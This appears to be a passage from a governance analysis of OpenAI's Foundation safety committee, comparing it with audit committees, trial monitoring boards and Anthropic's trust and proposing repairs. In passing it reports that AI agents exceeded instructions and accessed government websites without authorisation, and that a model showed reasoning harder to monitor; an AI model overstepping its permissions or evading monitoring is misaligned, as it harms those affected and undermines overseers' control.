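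The committee would benefit more from having its own staff than from either right. A few full-time experts could read test results in detail, talk to the company's researchers without a manager present, and follow up incidents between meetings. In November 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the new arrangements, particularly if Kolter's group "is actually able to hire staff". Ten months later Calvin co-signed Not For Private Gain's review, which found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company.

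The Foundation announced its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalisation. They work mainly on grants and general operations. They include Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads its grantmaking on resilience to AI, and Jacob Trefethen, who leads its life sciences work. By September the Foundation still had no chief executive.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Sam Altman why the nonprofit had gone so long without full-time employees. Altman answered that its main source of funding was equity, which it could not easily turn into cash, and that it had only "very recently" gained assets it could use to make grants, the Daily Journal reported. His answer explains the slow start to grantmaking better than it explains the lack of oversight staff. Since October 2025, paragraph 13 of the California MOU has required the company to provide the people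 and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, at no cost, so the Foundation could get help for the safety committee without selling shares.

If the committee lacks staff, the Foundation's board is also partly responsible. The board has the final say when the Foundation and the company disagree about what the Foundation needs, so the company could not simply refuse a request. Either the board has not asked for oversight staff, or it has asked and OpenAI has not announced the result. Not For Private Gain called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 13. The evidence supports little more than that, because the support agreement is private and the committee may use consultants or borrowed employees that outsiders don't know about.

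Borrowing employees from the company would only partly solve the problem. In *Tremont*, advisers with ties to the controller weakened the special committee that relied on them. An analyst who expects to return to the company may hesitate to recommend stopping its biggest launch. The committee would do better to choose its own experts and have the company pay for them.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified on the same day as Kolter. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He said the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain describes a worrying gap between this account and OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general.

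The criticism is partly unfair, because the question was about research and the Foundation is not a research organisation. But Taylor also assigned the job of ensuring safety to the business that the Foundation's committee is supposed to oversee. He leads the board that would have to request staff for the committee, so his view of what the Foundation is for could affect whether the committee gets any.

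### Changes among the people who assess risk

The committee's briefings also depend on how the company organises its safety work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Kolter had named it in May as one of OpenAI's main safety groups.

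OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both sides agree that senior people in different teams now handle different risks, so they disagree mostly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

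Whether someone combines the separate assessments matters more to the safety committee than the label does. Constantin argued that no single team now had a complete view. That could be a problem for a model like Astra, whose danger came from a combination of hacking skill, a possible tendency to exceed its instructions and reasoning that was harder to monitor. According to OpenAI, Jain is the person who can combine these assessments, which gives the committee one executive to question but also makes it depend heavily on Jain.

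*Dole* showed how much damage a single officer can do to a careful committee by giving it false information. No evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI has misled the safety committee. However, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified at the trial that Altman had once wrongly told her that the legal department had cleared a model to bypass a different body, an internal board that reviewed models before release. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury...* that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati said no.

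This is one former colleague's account of one conversation, but the failure it describes would be hard for a part-time committee to detect. Members cannot ask why a model skipped review if they never learn that it needed one. A written rule that lists which models must go to the committee and requires direct notice to Kolter of every exemption would make such a failure less likely.

### Deference or deterrence?

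Two formal requests for delay and no publicly known halt could fit either a deferential committee or one that managers fear, because managers who expect a refusal can hold a model back themselves. Political scientists call this the rule of anticipated reactions. For example, a president may seldom veto a bill because the legislature does not pass bills it expects him to veto.

Suppose that OpenAI finishes twenty models, and that a strict, fully informed committee would refuse four of them:

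- If managers predict the committee perfectly, they hold back those four and submit sixteen. The committee halts none.
- If managers foresee only three of the four refusals, they hold back three and submit seventeen. The committee halts one.
- If the committee would in fact approve anything, and managers know it, they can submit all twenty. The committee again halts none.

In this example, the number of halts depends both on how strict the committee is and on how often managers misjudge it. The number of models that managers hold back is not a decisive measure of the committee's strictness either, since managers may be cautious for reasons unrelated to the committee.

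It is unclear whether the committee influenced OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision came nineteen days after Christiano, who had just warned of a catastrophic loss of control, joined the committee, and managers might have expected harder questions from him. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution that month, any of which could explain the decision without the committee. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Altman was calling for the industry to slow down, OpenAI's president was due at a White House meeting on AI the day after the decision, and California's attorney general was investigating the company.

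Kolter's two requests rule out the possibility that the committee never asks for anything. Evidence about how managers and members behaved around each decision would be much more useful than a larger count of requests.

| Evidence | What would suggest deterrence | What would suggest deference |
|---|---|---|
| Launch plans | Managers leave time for the committee's review and plan for a refusal | Managers fix the launch date before the committee has seen the test results |
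| Messages among managers | They postpone a model because they expect the committee to object | They discuss the committee only as a step to complete |
| Changes during a delay | The company adds safeguards that members asked for | The model goes out unchanged after a short wait |
| Cost of the delays | Some affected important launches | All were brief or commercially trivial |
| Approvals | Members record their doubts and set conditions | Members approve on management's summary alone |

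The best evidence would be a case in which managers argued for a release, the committee refused, and the model stayed unreleased even though this hurt the company. It would also show that the committee's decision was binding in practice, whatever the unpublished contract says. A case in which the committee backed down after managers argued for a release would be just as informative.

Christiano is the member whose willingness to refuse is easiest to judge from outside. On a podcast published on 16 November, he said that AI developers should pause improvements to their training algorithms "right now" because their security was too weak to prevent theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thought that fixing the security would take at least months, and he admitted that few people shared his view.

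Christiano said he was speaking as a private citizen, not reporting the board's views. He may have argued for such a pause inside the committee and lost, or he may never have proposed one there. He also wanted to stop development work, and the committee's power over development is less clear than its power over releases. His remarks are good evidence that one member would vote to refuse something the company wants, but he would need allies on the committee. Outsiders have far less evidence of how D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman would vote.

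### What OpenAI could publish

Some secrecy is reasonable. Employees may speak more freely to a committee that will not publish their doubts, and members may find it easier to halt a model if doing so won't lead to headlines about a dangerous product. Publishing detailed reasons could also help attackers or competitors.

These arguments do not justify hiding everything. In November 2025, Kolter cited confidentiality when he declined to say whether the committee had ever intervened. Six months later he gave the number of formal requests in open court, which did no obvious harm. OpenAI could publish how many models the committee reviews each year, how many it delays and for how long, and whether management objected, without revealing anything about a model's weaknesses. When Christiano joined the committee, he wrote that developers could share evidence about risk and how well their safeguards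 work.

OpenAI could publish such figures in the public report on progress towards its mission, which its agreements with the attorneys general require at least once a year. The first was due around late October 2026, counting from the recapitalisation. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not published one by early September, and it is unclear whether one has appeared since.

The coalition asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when and how the committee had required safeguards or delayed releases, and what it had known before the Hugging Face attack. It also wanted specific numbers for the committee's funding and staff, so that outsiders could track them from year to year. The agreements require only a report on progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could fill it with grants and new products and say little about oversight.

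The company also writes the report, although the committee is supposed to oversee the company. A short statement from the committee itself, which Kolter could sign and any member could dissent from, would be more credible. It would also give the attorneys general something specific to ask about at their regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders.

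## Would a committee with no shared members do better?

OpenAI could fill its safety committee with people who have no vote on the company's board. Those members would never have to judge a model after approving a sales plan that depends on it. But they might know less about the company, and managers who disliked a halt could dismiss them as outsiders.

### The case for overlap

OpenAI says it shares directors between the two boards "to avoid fragmented governance". In practice, sharing directors could make a halt easier to enforce. If a committee with no shared members halted a launch, the company's board might dispute whether the halt was binding, and the two boards could end up in court over a finished model. A dual director who votes for a halt at the Foundation can defend it to the company's board the next day. Dual directors also see budgets and product plans months before a model is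 ready, so they can ask for safeguards while there is still time to build them.

Economists have added an argument about information. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, modelled a chief executive who wants his board's advice but does not want it to overrule him. The *Journal of Finance* published a later version in 2007. The model has four steps:

1. Stockholders choose how independent the board will be.
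2. The chief executive learns something about the company's options and decides whether to tell the board.
3. The board gathers information of its own and decides how closely to monitor him.
4. If the monitoring succeeds, the board chooses the project. Otherwise he chooses it, after hearing the board's advice.

When a chief executive tells the board more, its advice improves, but it can also impose its own choice more easily. An independent board monitors him more closely, so he has more to lose by being candid. Past a certain level of independence he stops sharing what he knows, and stockholders may do better with a friendlier board.

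As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose the chief executive values keeping control at 10 and well-informed advice at 3, and gets nothing if the board takes over.

| Board | Chance it takes over if uninformed | Chance it takes over if informed | His payoff from silence | His payoff from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 10% | 20% | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| Independent | 30% | 60% | 7.0 | 5.2 |

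He does better by confiding in the friendly board and keeping quiet with the independent one.

The model supports OpenAI's arrangement less than it first appears to, because the chief executive's dilemma arises only when the same board both advises and monitors him. Adams and Ferreira also considered countries such as Germany, where a supervisory board monitors a separate management board. They found that greater independence could hurt stockholders under a single board but not under two. They suggested that an audit committee does some of a supervisory board's work.

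OpenAI's safety committee mainly monitors management, which can get advice from the company's board. On this reasoning, OpenAI could keep a friendly company board and still have a fully separate safety committee. But a manager gains nothing by confiding in people who only monitor him, so a separate committee would need ways to get information that don't depend on his goodwill.

The theory is hard to test because companies do not choose directors at random. A struggling company may add independent directors, which can make independence look harmful. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach therefore suggest reading many studies as evidence about both how companies select directors and what those directors do. Large studies of American companies have generally found no consistent link between board independence and performance.

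Rules that force companies to change their boards provide better evidence. In 2010 the economists Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied companies that had to add outside directors in the early 2000s. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where they could not. Olubunmi Faleye, Rani Hoitash and Udi Hoitash found in 2011 that boards whose independent directors monitored heavily were better at disciplining chief executives, but their companies innovated less and made worse acquisitions. In 2014 Christopher Armstrong, John Core and Wayne Guay found that companies became more transparent to investors after new rules made them appoint more independent directors, which suggests that such directors can also demand information.

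None of these economists measured whether boards prevent harm to the public, so their results provide little direct evidence about AI safety. The finding about the difficulty of getting information is still relevant, because few businesses are harder for an outsider to understand than a frontier AI developer. It is a stronger reason to choose members who know the subject and give them staff than to give them seats on the company's board, because serving on the board would not teach them how to interpret a safety evaluation.

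### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI has already had a board with few commercial ties. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board still governed the whole business, and its outside directors held no shares in OpenAI. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

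Stokel-Walker describes the employee revolt and investor pressure that followed. On 20 November Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, said it would hire Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, was among them. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

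Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. A law firm that later reviewed the events for the new board found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to Altman's dismissal. It also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

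The directors thus had the legal power to dismiss him and were independent enough to use it, but they had no protection against retaliation. Without anyone challenging the board's authority in court, the employees could quit and leave it in control of an almost empty company. Microsoft had the money, the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology to put them to work elsewhere.

The directors may also have lacked information. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Adams and Ferreira's model predicts that managers will withhold information from an independent board, but OpenAI's managers may simply not have expected ChatGPT to matter much, since they launched it as a research preview.

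A halt would probably provoke less anger than the 2023 dismissal did, because it postpones a product and leaves the chief executive in his job. The committee could also explain its decision, whereas the 2023 board never gave employees a detailed reason. Employees may even support a halt, since OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But investors now value the company at about fourteen times its 2023 valuation of $86 billion, so employees and investors have far more to lose from a long delay.

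D'Angelo's vote complicates the case against dual directors. He is now one of the committee's three dual members, and he voted to dismiss Altman while running a business that sold access to OpenAI's models. That vote is stronger evidence that he is willing to resist management than any formal finding of independence. At the time, however, he did not sit on a separate commercial board or owe duties to its stockholders.

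*Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law review article on the 2023 board crisis, discusses requiring AI start-ups to have a board committee on security and safety. Such a rule would guarantee that someone was responsible for both, but it would not have saved the 2023 board, whose members already had more power than any committee.

### Audit committees

Congress dealt with a related problem in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Managers prepare a company's accounts, and they had often chosen and paid the outside auditors who checked their work. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made the audit committee of each listed company's board responsible for choosing and paying the auditors.

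Every member of the audit committee must be independent and may not accept consulting or advisory fees from the company. One member of Enron's audit committee had earned $72,000 a year in such fees. The committee hires the auditor, chooses its own lawyers and other advisers, and decides how much the company must pay them. It must also give employees a way to report accounting concerns anonymously.

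Even this rule allows some shared directors. Under the regulation that implements section 301, an audit committee member may sit on the boards of both a listed company and its affiliate if the member is otherwise independent of each and receives only ordinary board fees. Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman might pass that test if they earn nothing else from OpenAI. The exception makes sense for accounting because both boards ordinarily need accurate accounts, but it fits a release decision less well because the commercial board may want a launch that the safety committee should refuse.

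The audit committee's strength comes partly from the company's need for an auditor's opinion. A listed company cannot file a complete annual report without one, and it risks losing its listing if it goes too long without one. If the auditor resigns, the company must announce this within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the auditor. In October 2024 the auditor of Super Micro Computer, a server maker, resigned and said it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it. The shares fell by about a third in a day. A special committee later found the auditor's concerns unsupported, so a public refusal can lower a company's share price even when the refusal may have been mistaken.

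Section 301 leaves one gap that also affects OpenAI's safety committee. The board normally appoints the audit committee's members and can replace them.

### Committees that recommend stopping clinical trials

Large clinical trials often have a data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians who are not otherwise involved in the trial. The sponsor, usually a drug company, appoints and pays them. In a blinded trial, patients, their doctors and the sponsor do not know who is receiving the drug. A separate statistician shows the committee the results for each group as they come in. The committee then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, but the sponsor decides.

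In December 2006 such a committee was monitoring Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug, in about 15,000 patients. It found that 82 patients taking torcetrapib with an older drug had died, compared with 51 taking the older drug alone, and recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer did so the same day and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million. Two days earlier its chief executive had praised torcetrapib to investors. Pfizer's shares fell by more than 10 per cent on the next trading day.

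The committee could not give Pfizer orders. Pfizer followed its advice because ignoring it would have been very hard to defend to regulators, to the ethics boards that protect patients, or to a jury if more patients died. The US Food and Drug Administration can also halt a trial itself. The committee's members had no reason to fear that management would withhold bad results, because they saw the comparison before management did.

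A safety committee at an AI developer could partly copy the information arrangement by having an outside laboratory send test results to the committee and the company at the same time. The clear stopping rule would be harder to copy. A trial committee can compare deaths in two groups, and it usually agrees in advance how large a difference would justify stopping. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model will help cause a catastrophe, so a company could more easily argue that the committee had misjudged the risk.

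### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, gives an outside body power over its board instead of over its releases. It went public on 19 November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors through a special class of stock with no economic rights. The seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

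The trustees are more separate from the business than anyone on OpenAI's safety committee is known to be. Anthropic (2026) said when Ben Bernanke became a trustee that the trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no shares in the company. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), they also chose their own successors and served one-year terms before the offering.

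But the trust does not normally decide on releases. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the October version of the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate, under Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

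Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes one important exception in the policy. If Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because its model adds little to the danger that other developers' models already pose, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report, so silence from the trust should block the plan. The exception covers an argument that a company under competitive pressure will find very tempting. Sharma still asks who would make sure that Anthropic obtained the approvals before going ahead.

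Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both, but both also sit on the commercial board. The committee helps oversee model safety, but no public document appears to give it a veto. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to leave release decisions to the board.

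Anthropic's directors must also balance stockholders' financial interests against the mission, whereas OpenAI's mission-only clause bars its directors from considering those interests in safety decisions. An Anthropic director who voted against a profitable launch would therefore have less support from the company's charter than an OpenAI director would.

If the trustees thought a launch was reckless, their main remedy would be to replace directors, which takes time and could provoke the kind of revolt that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Outside stockholders can do little to enforce the trust's terms, because to sue they must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep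 them throughout the lawsuit.

The four designs separate their members from management in different ways.

| | Audit committee | Data monitoring committee | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | The company's board | The trial's sponsor | The existing trustees | The Foundation's board |
| Who can remove them | The company's board | Usually the sponsor | Trustees, by not renewing a one-year term | The Foundation's board |
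| Who pays for its work | The company, which must pay for the advisers the committee chooses | The sponsor | Not clear, but trustees hold no shares | The Foundation, with free support from the company |
| What happens if it does nothing | The company has no new auditor's opinion to file | The trial continues | Management decides, except where the trust must approve the risk report | The company can probably release the model |
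| Whether refusals become public | An auditor's resignation does | A stopped trial usually does | No known requirement | No known requirement |

No design is best in every row. The trust protects its members best but is least involved in individual decisions. Data monitoring committees have the best information but can only recommend. The audit committee's members are no safer from removal than OpenAI's, but management takes them seriously because it cannot file its accounts without an auditor they have hired.

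### Repairing an overlapping committee

OpenAI could borrow features from these designs without removing every dual director. Seven changes would each address a different weakness.

| Repair | Weakness it addresses | Main cost | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of Foundation-only members | Dual directors can outvote the others | Fewer members know the company's plans | A board resolution |
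| A halt if any two members want one | A minority that sees a danger cannot act | More mistaken halts | A change to the Foundation's charter, or a contract with the company |
| No release without a recorded yes | Silence or absence can let a model through | Launches wait for part-time directors | A contract with the company |
| Removal only for cause | The board can replace members who refuse | Poor members are hard to remove | A change to the Foundation's charter |
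| Its own staff and counsel | Members depend on management's account | Salaries, and more people with access to secrets | A board resolution |
| Publication of halts | Outsiders cannot see an override | A falling share price, and hints for attackers | A board resolution, and a contract if the company's secrets are involved |
| Attorneys general must consent to changes | The board can undo the other repairs | Delay and political pressure | New agreements with the states |

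A Foundation-only majority would be easy to create, because only one dual member would need to leave the company's board or give up a committee seat to a new Foundation-only director. Either step would also make recusal practical, because the two remaining dual members could recuse themselves and leave a quorum of three. But dual directors would still hold at least eight seats on the full board, and a later resolution could reverse the change.

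Letting any two members halt a release would stop more dangerous models, but also more safe ones. Suppose each of the five members, judging independently, has a 50 per cent chance of objecting to a dangerous model and a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a safe one.

| Votes needed for a halt | Dangerous models halted | Safe models halted |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 50% | 0.9% |
| Two | 81% | 8.1% |

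If one model in twenty is dangerous, the two-member rule is worthwhile as long as releasing a dangerous model does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as halting a safe one. A catastrophe would easily meet that condition, but a modest security flaw might not. Real members discuss the evidence and read the same briefings, so their judgements would not be independent, and the two rules would differ less than calculated here.

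The Foundation's board could not adopt the two-member rule by resolution, because it cannot lower the vote a committee needs below a majority of those present. The Foundation's charter could allow the rule. Alternatively, the company could agree by contract not to release a model while two members object in writing. A time limit of perhaps thirty days, after which the full committee would have to vote, would reduce the harm from mistaken objections.

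The company's unpublished contract with the Foundation may already require approval before each release. If it does, publishing that term would be enough. If not, the parties would have to amend the contract and decide which updates are too small to need approval. Written records matter too. Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to require documents written at the time of each decision to show that the committee considered only the mission. Sharma argues that anyone who overrides a safeguard should have to give their name and reasons before the release, so that the chief executive cannot "proceed first and explain later."

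A rule that the board can remove committee members only for cause would be weak if the board could repeal it. The Foundation has no stockholders to vote on charter changes, so its directors can probably amend the charter themselves. Repealing the rule would therefore need to require a supermajority or an outsider's consent. A narrower version would freeze the committee's membership and powers for sixty days after any halt. The board could still replace an ineffective member at other times, but not to get a particular model released.

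Section 301 offers a good template for staff and counsel, since it lets the committee choose its advisers and has the company pay for them. The safety committee has no known staff. Ten specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $10 million a year, or 1 per cent of what the Foundation planned in March to spend over the following year. Section 301's anonymous reporting channel is also worth copying. With such a channel, an OpenAI employee worried by the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack could have written to the committee without asking a manager.

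Publication could make directors hesitate to vote for a halt if they expect investors to react badly, as investors can do to bad news. Pfizer's and Super Micro's share prices both fell in this way. OpenAI could reduce that pressure by waiting a few months to publish halts, while publishing overrides immediately. Once the company's shares trade publicly, secrecy will have a drawback too, because employees and directors who know of an important unannounced halt generally could not lawfully trade them.

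Requiring an attorney general's consent would prevent the board from undoing the other repairs on its own. California is now entitled only to notice when the Foundation changes the committee's authority. Attorneys general are elected in both states, and one might withhold consent to win unrelated concessions or grant it to avoid a fight with a large employer. Limiting the consent requirement to changes in the committee's rules and membership would keep politicians out of individual release decisions.

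None of the seven repairs would make a halt less expensive, and the cost of its decision defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, the finance chief should model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills, customer obligations and pay that would continue. For example, Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. Losing a full quarter's revenue would therefore use up about 13 per cent of the cash. Delaying one model would cost much less because the older models would keep selling.

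Anthropic could evidently survive a 90-day delay. Repeated or indefinite halts would be harder to bear, because it has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing on the assumption that its revenue will keep growing. OpenAI has not published comparable figures, but its offering documents should allow investors to do the same calculation.

The Foundation's board could pass the simpler fixes at its next meeting, but nine of its eleven members would be voting to limit boards they sit on. The attorneys general secured the existing safeguards when OpenAI needed them not to oppose its recapitalisation. OpenAI does not appear to need their approval to sell shares, so they have less leverage this time. They could still press for changes before the offering, when a public dispute with either state would be most awkward for the company.
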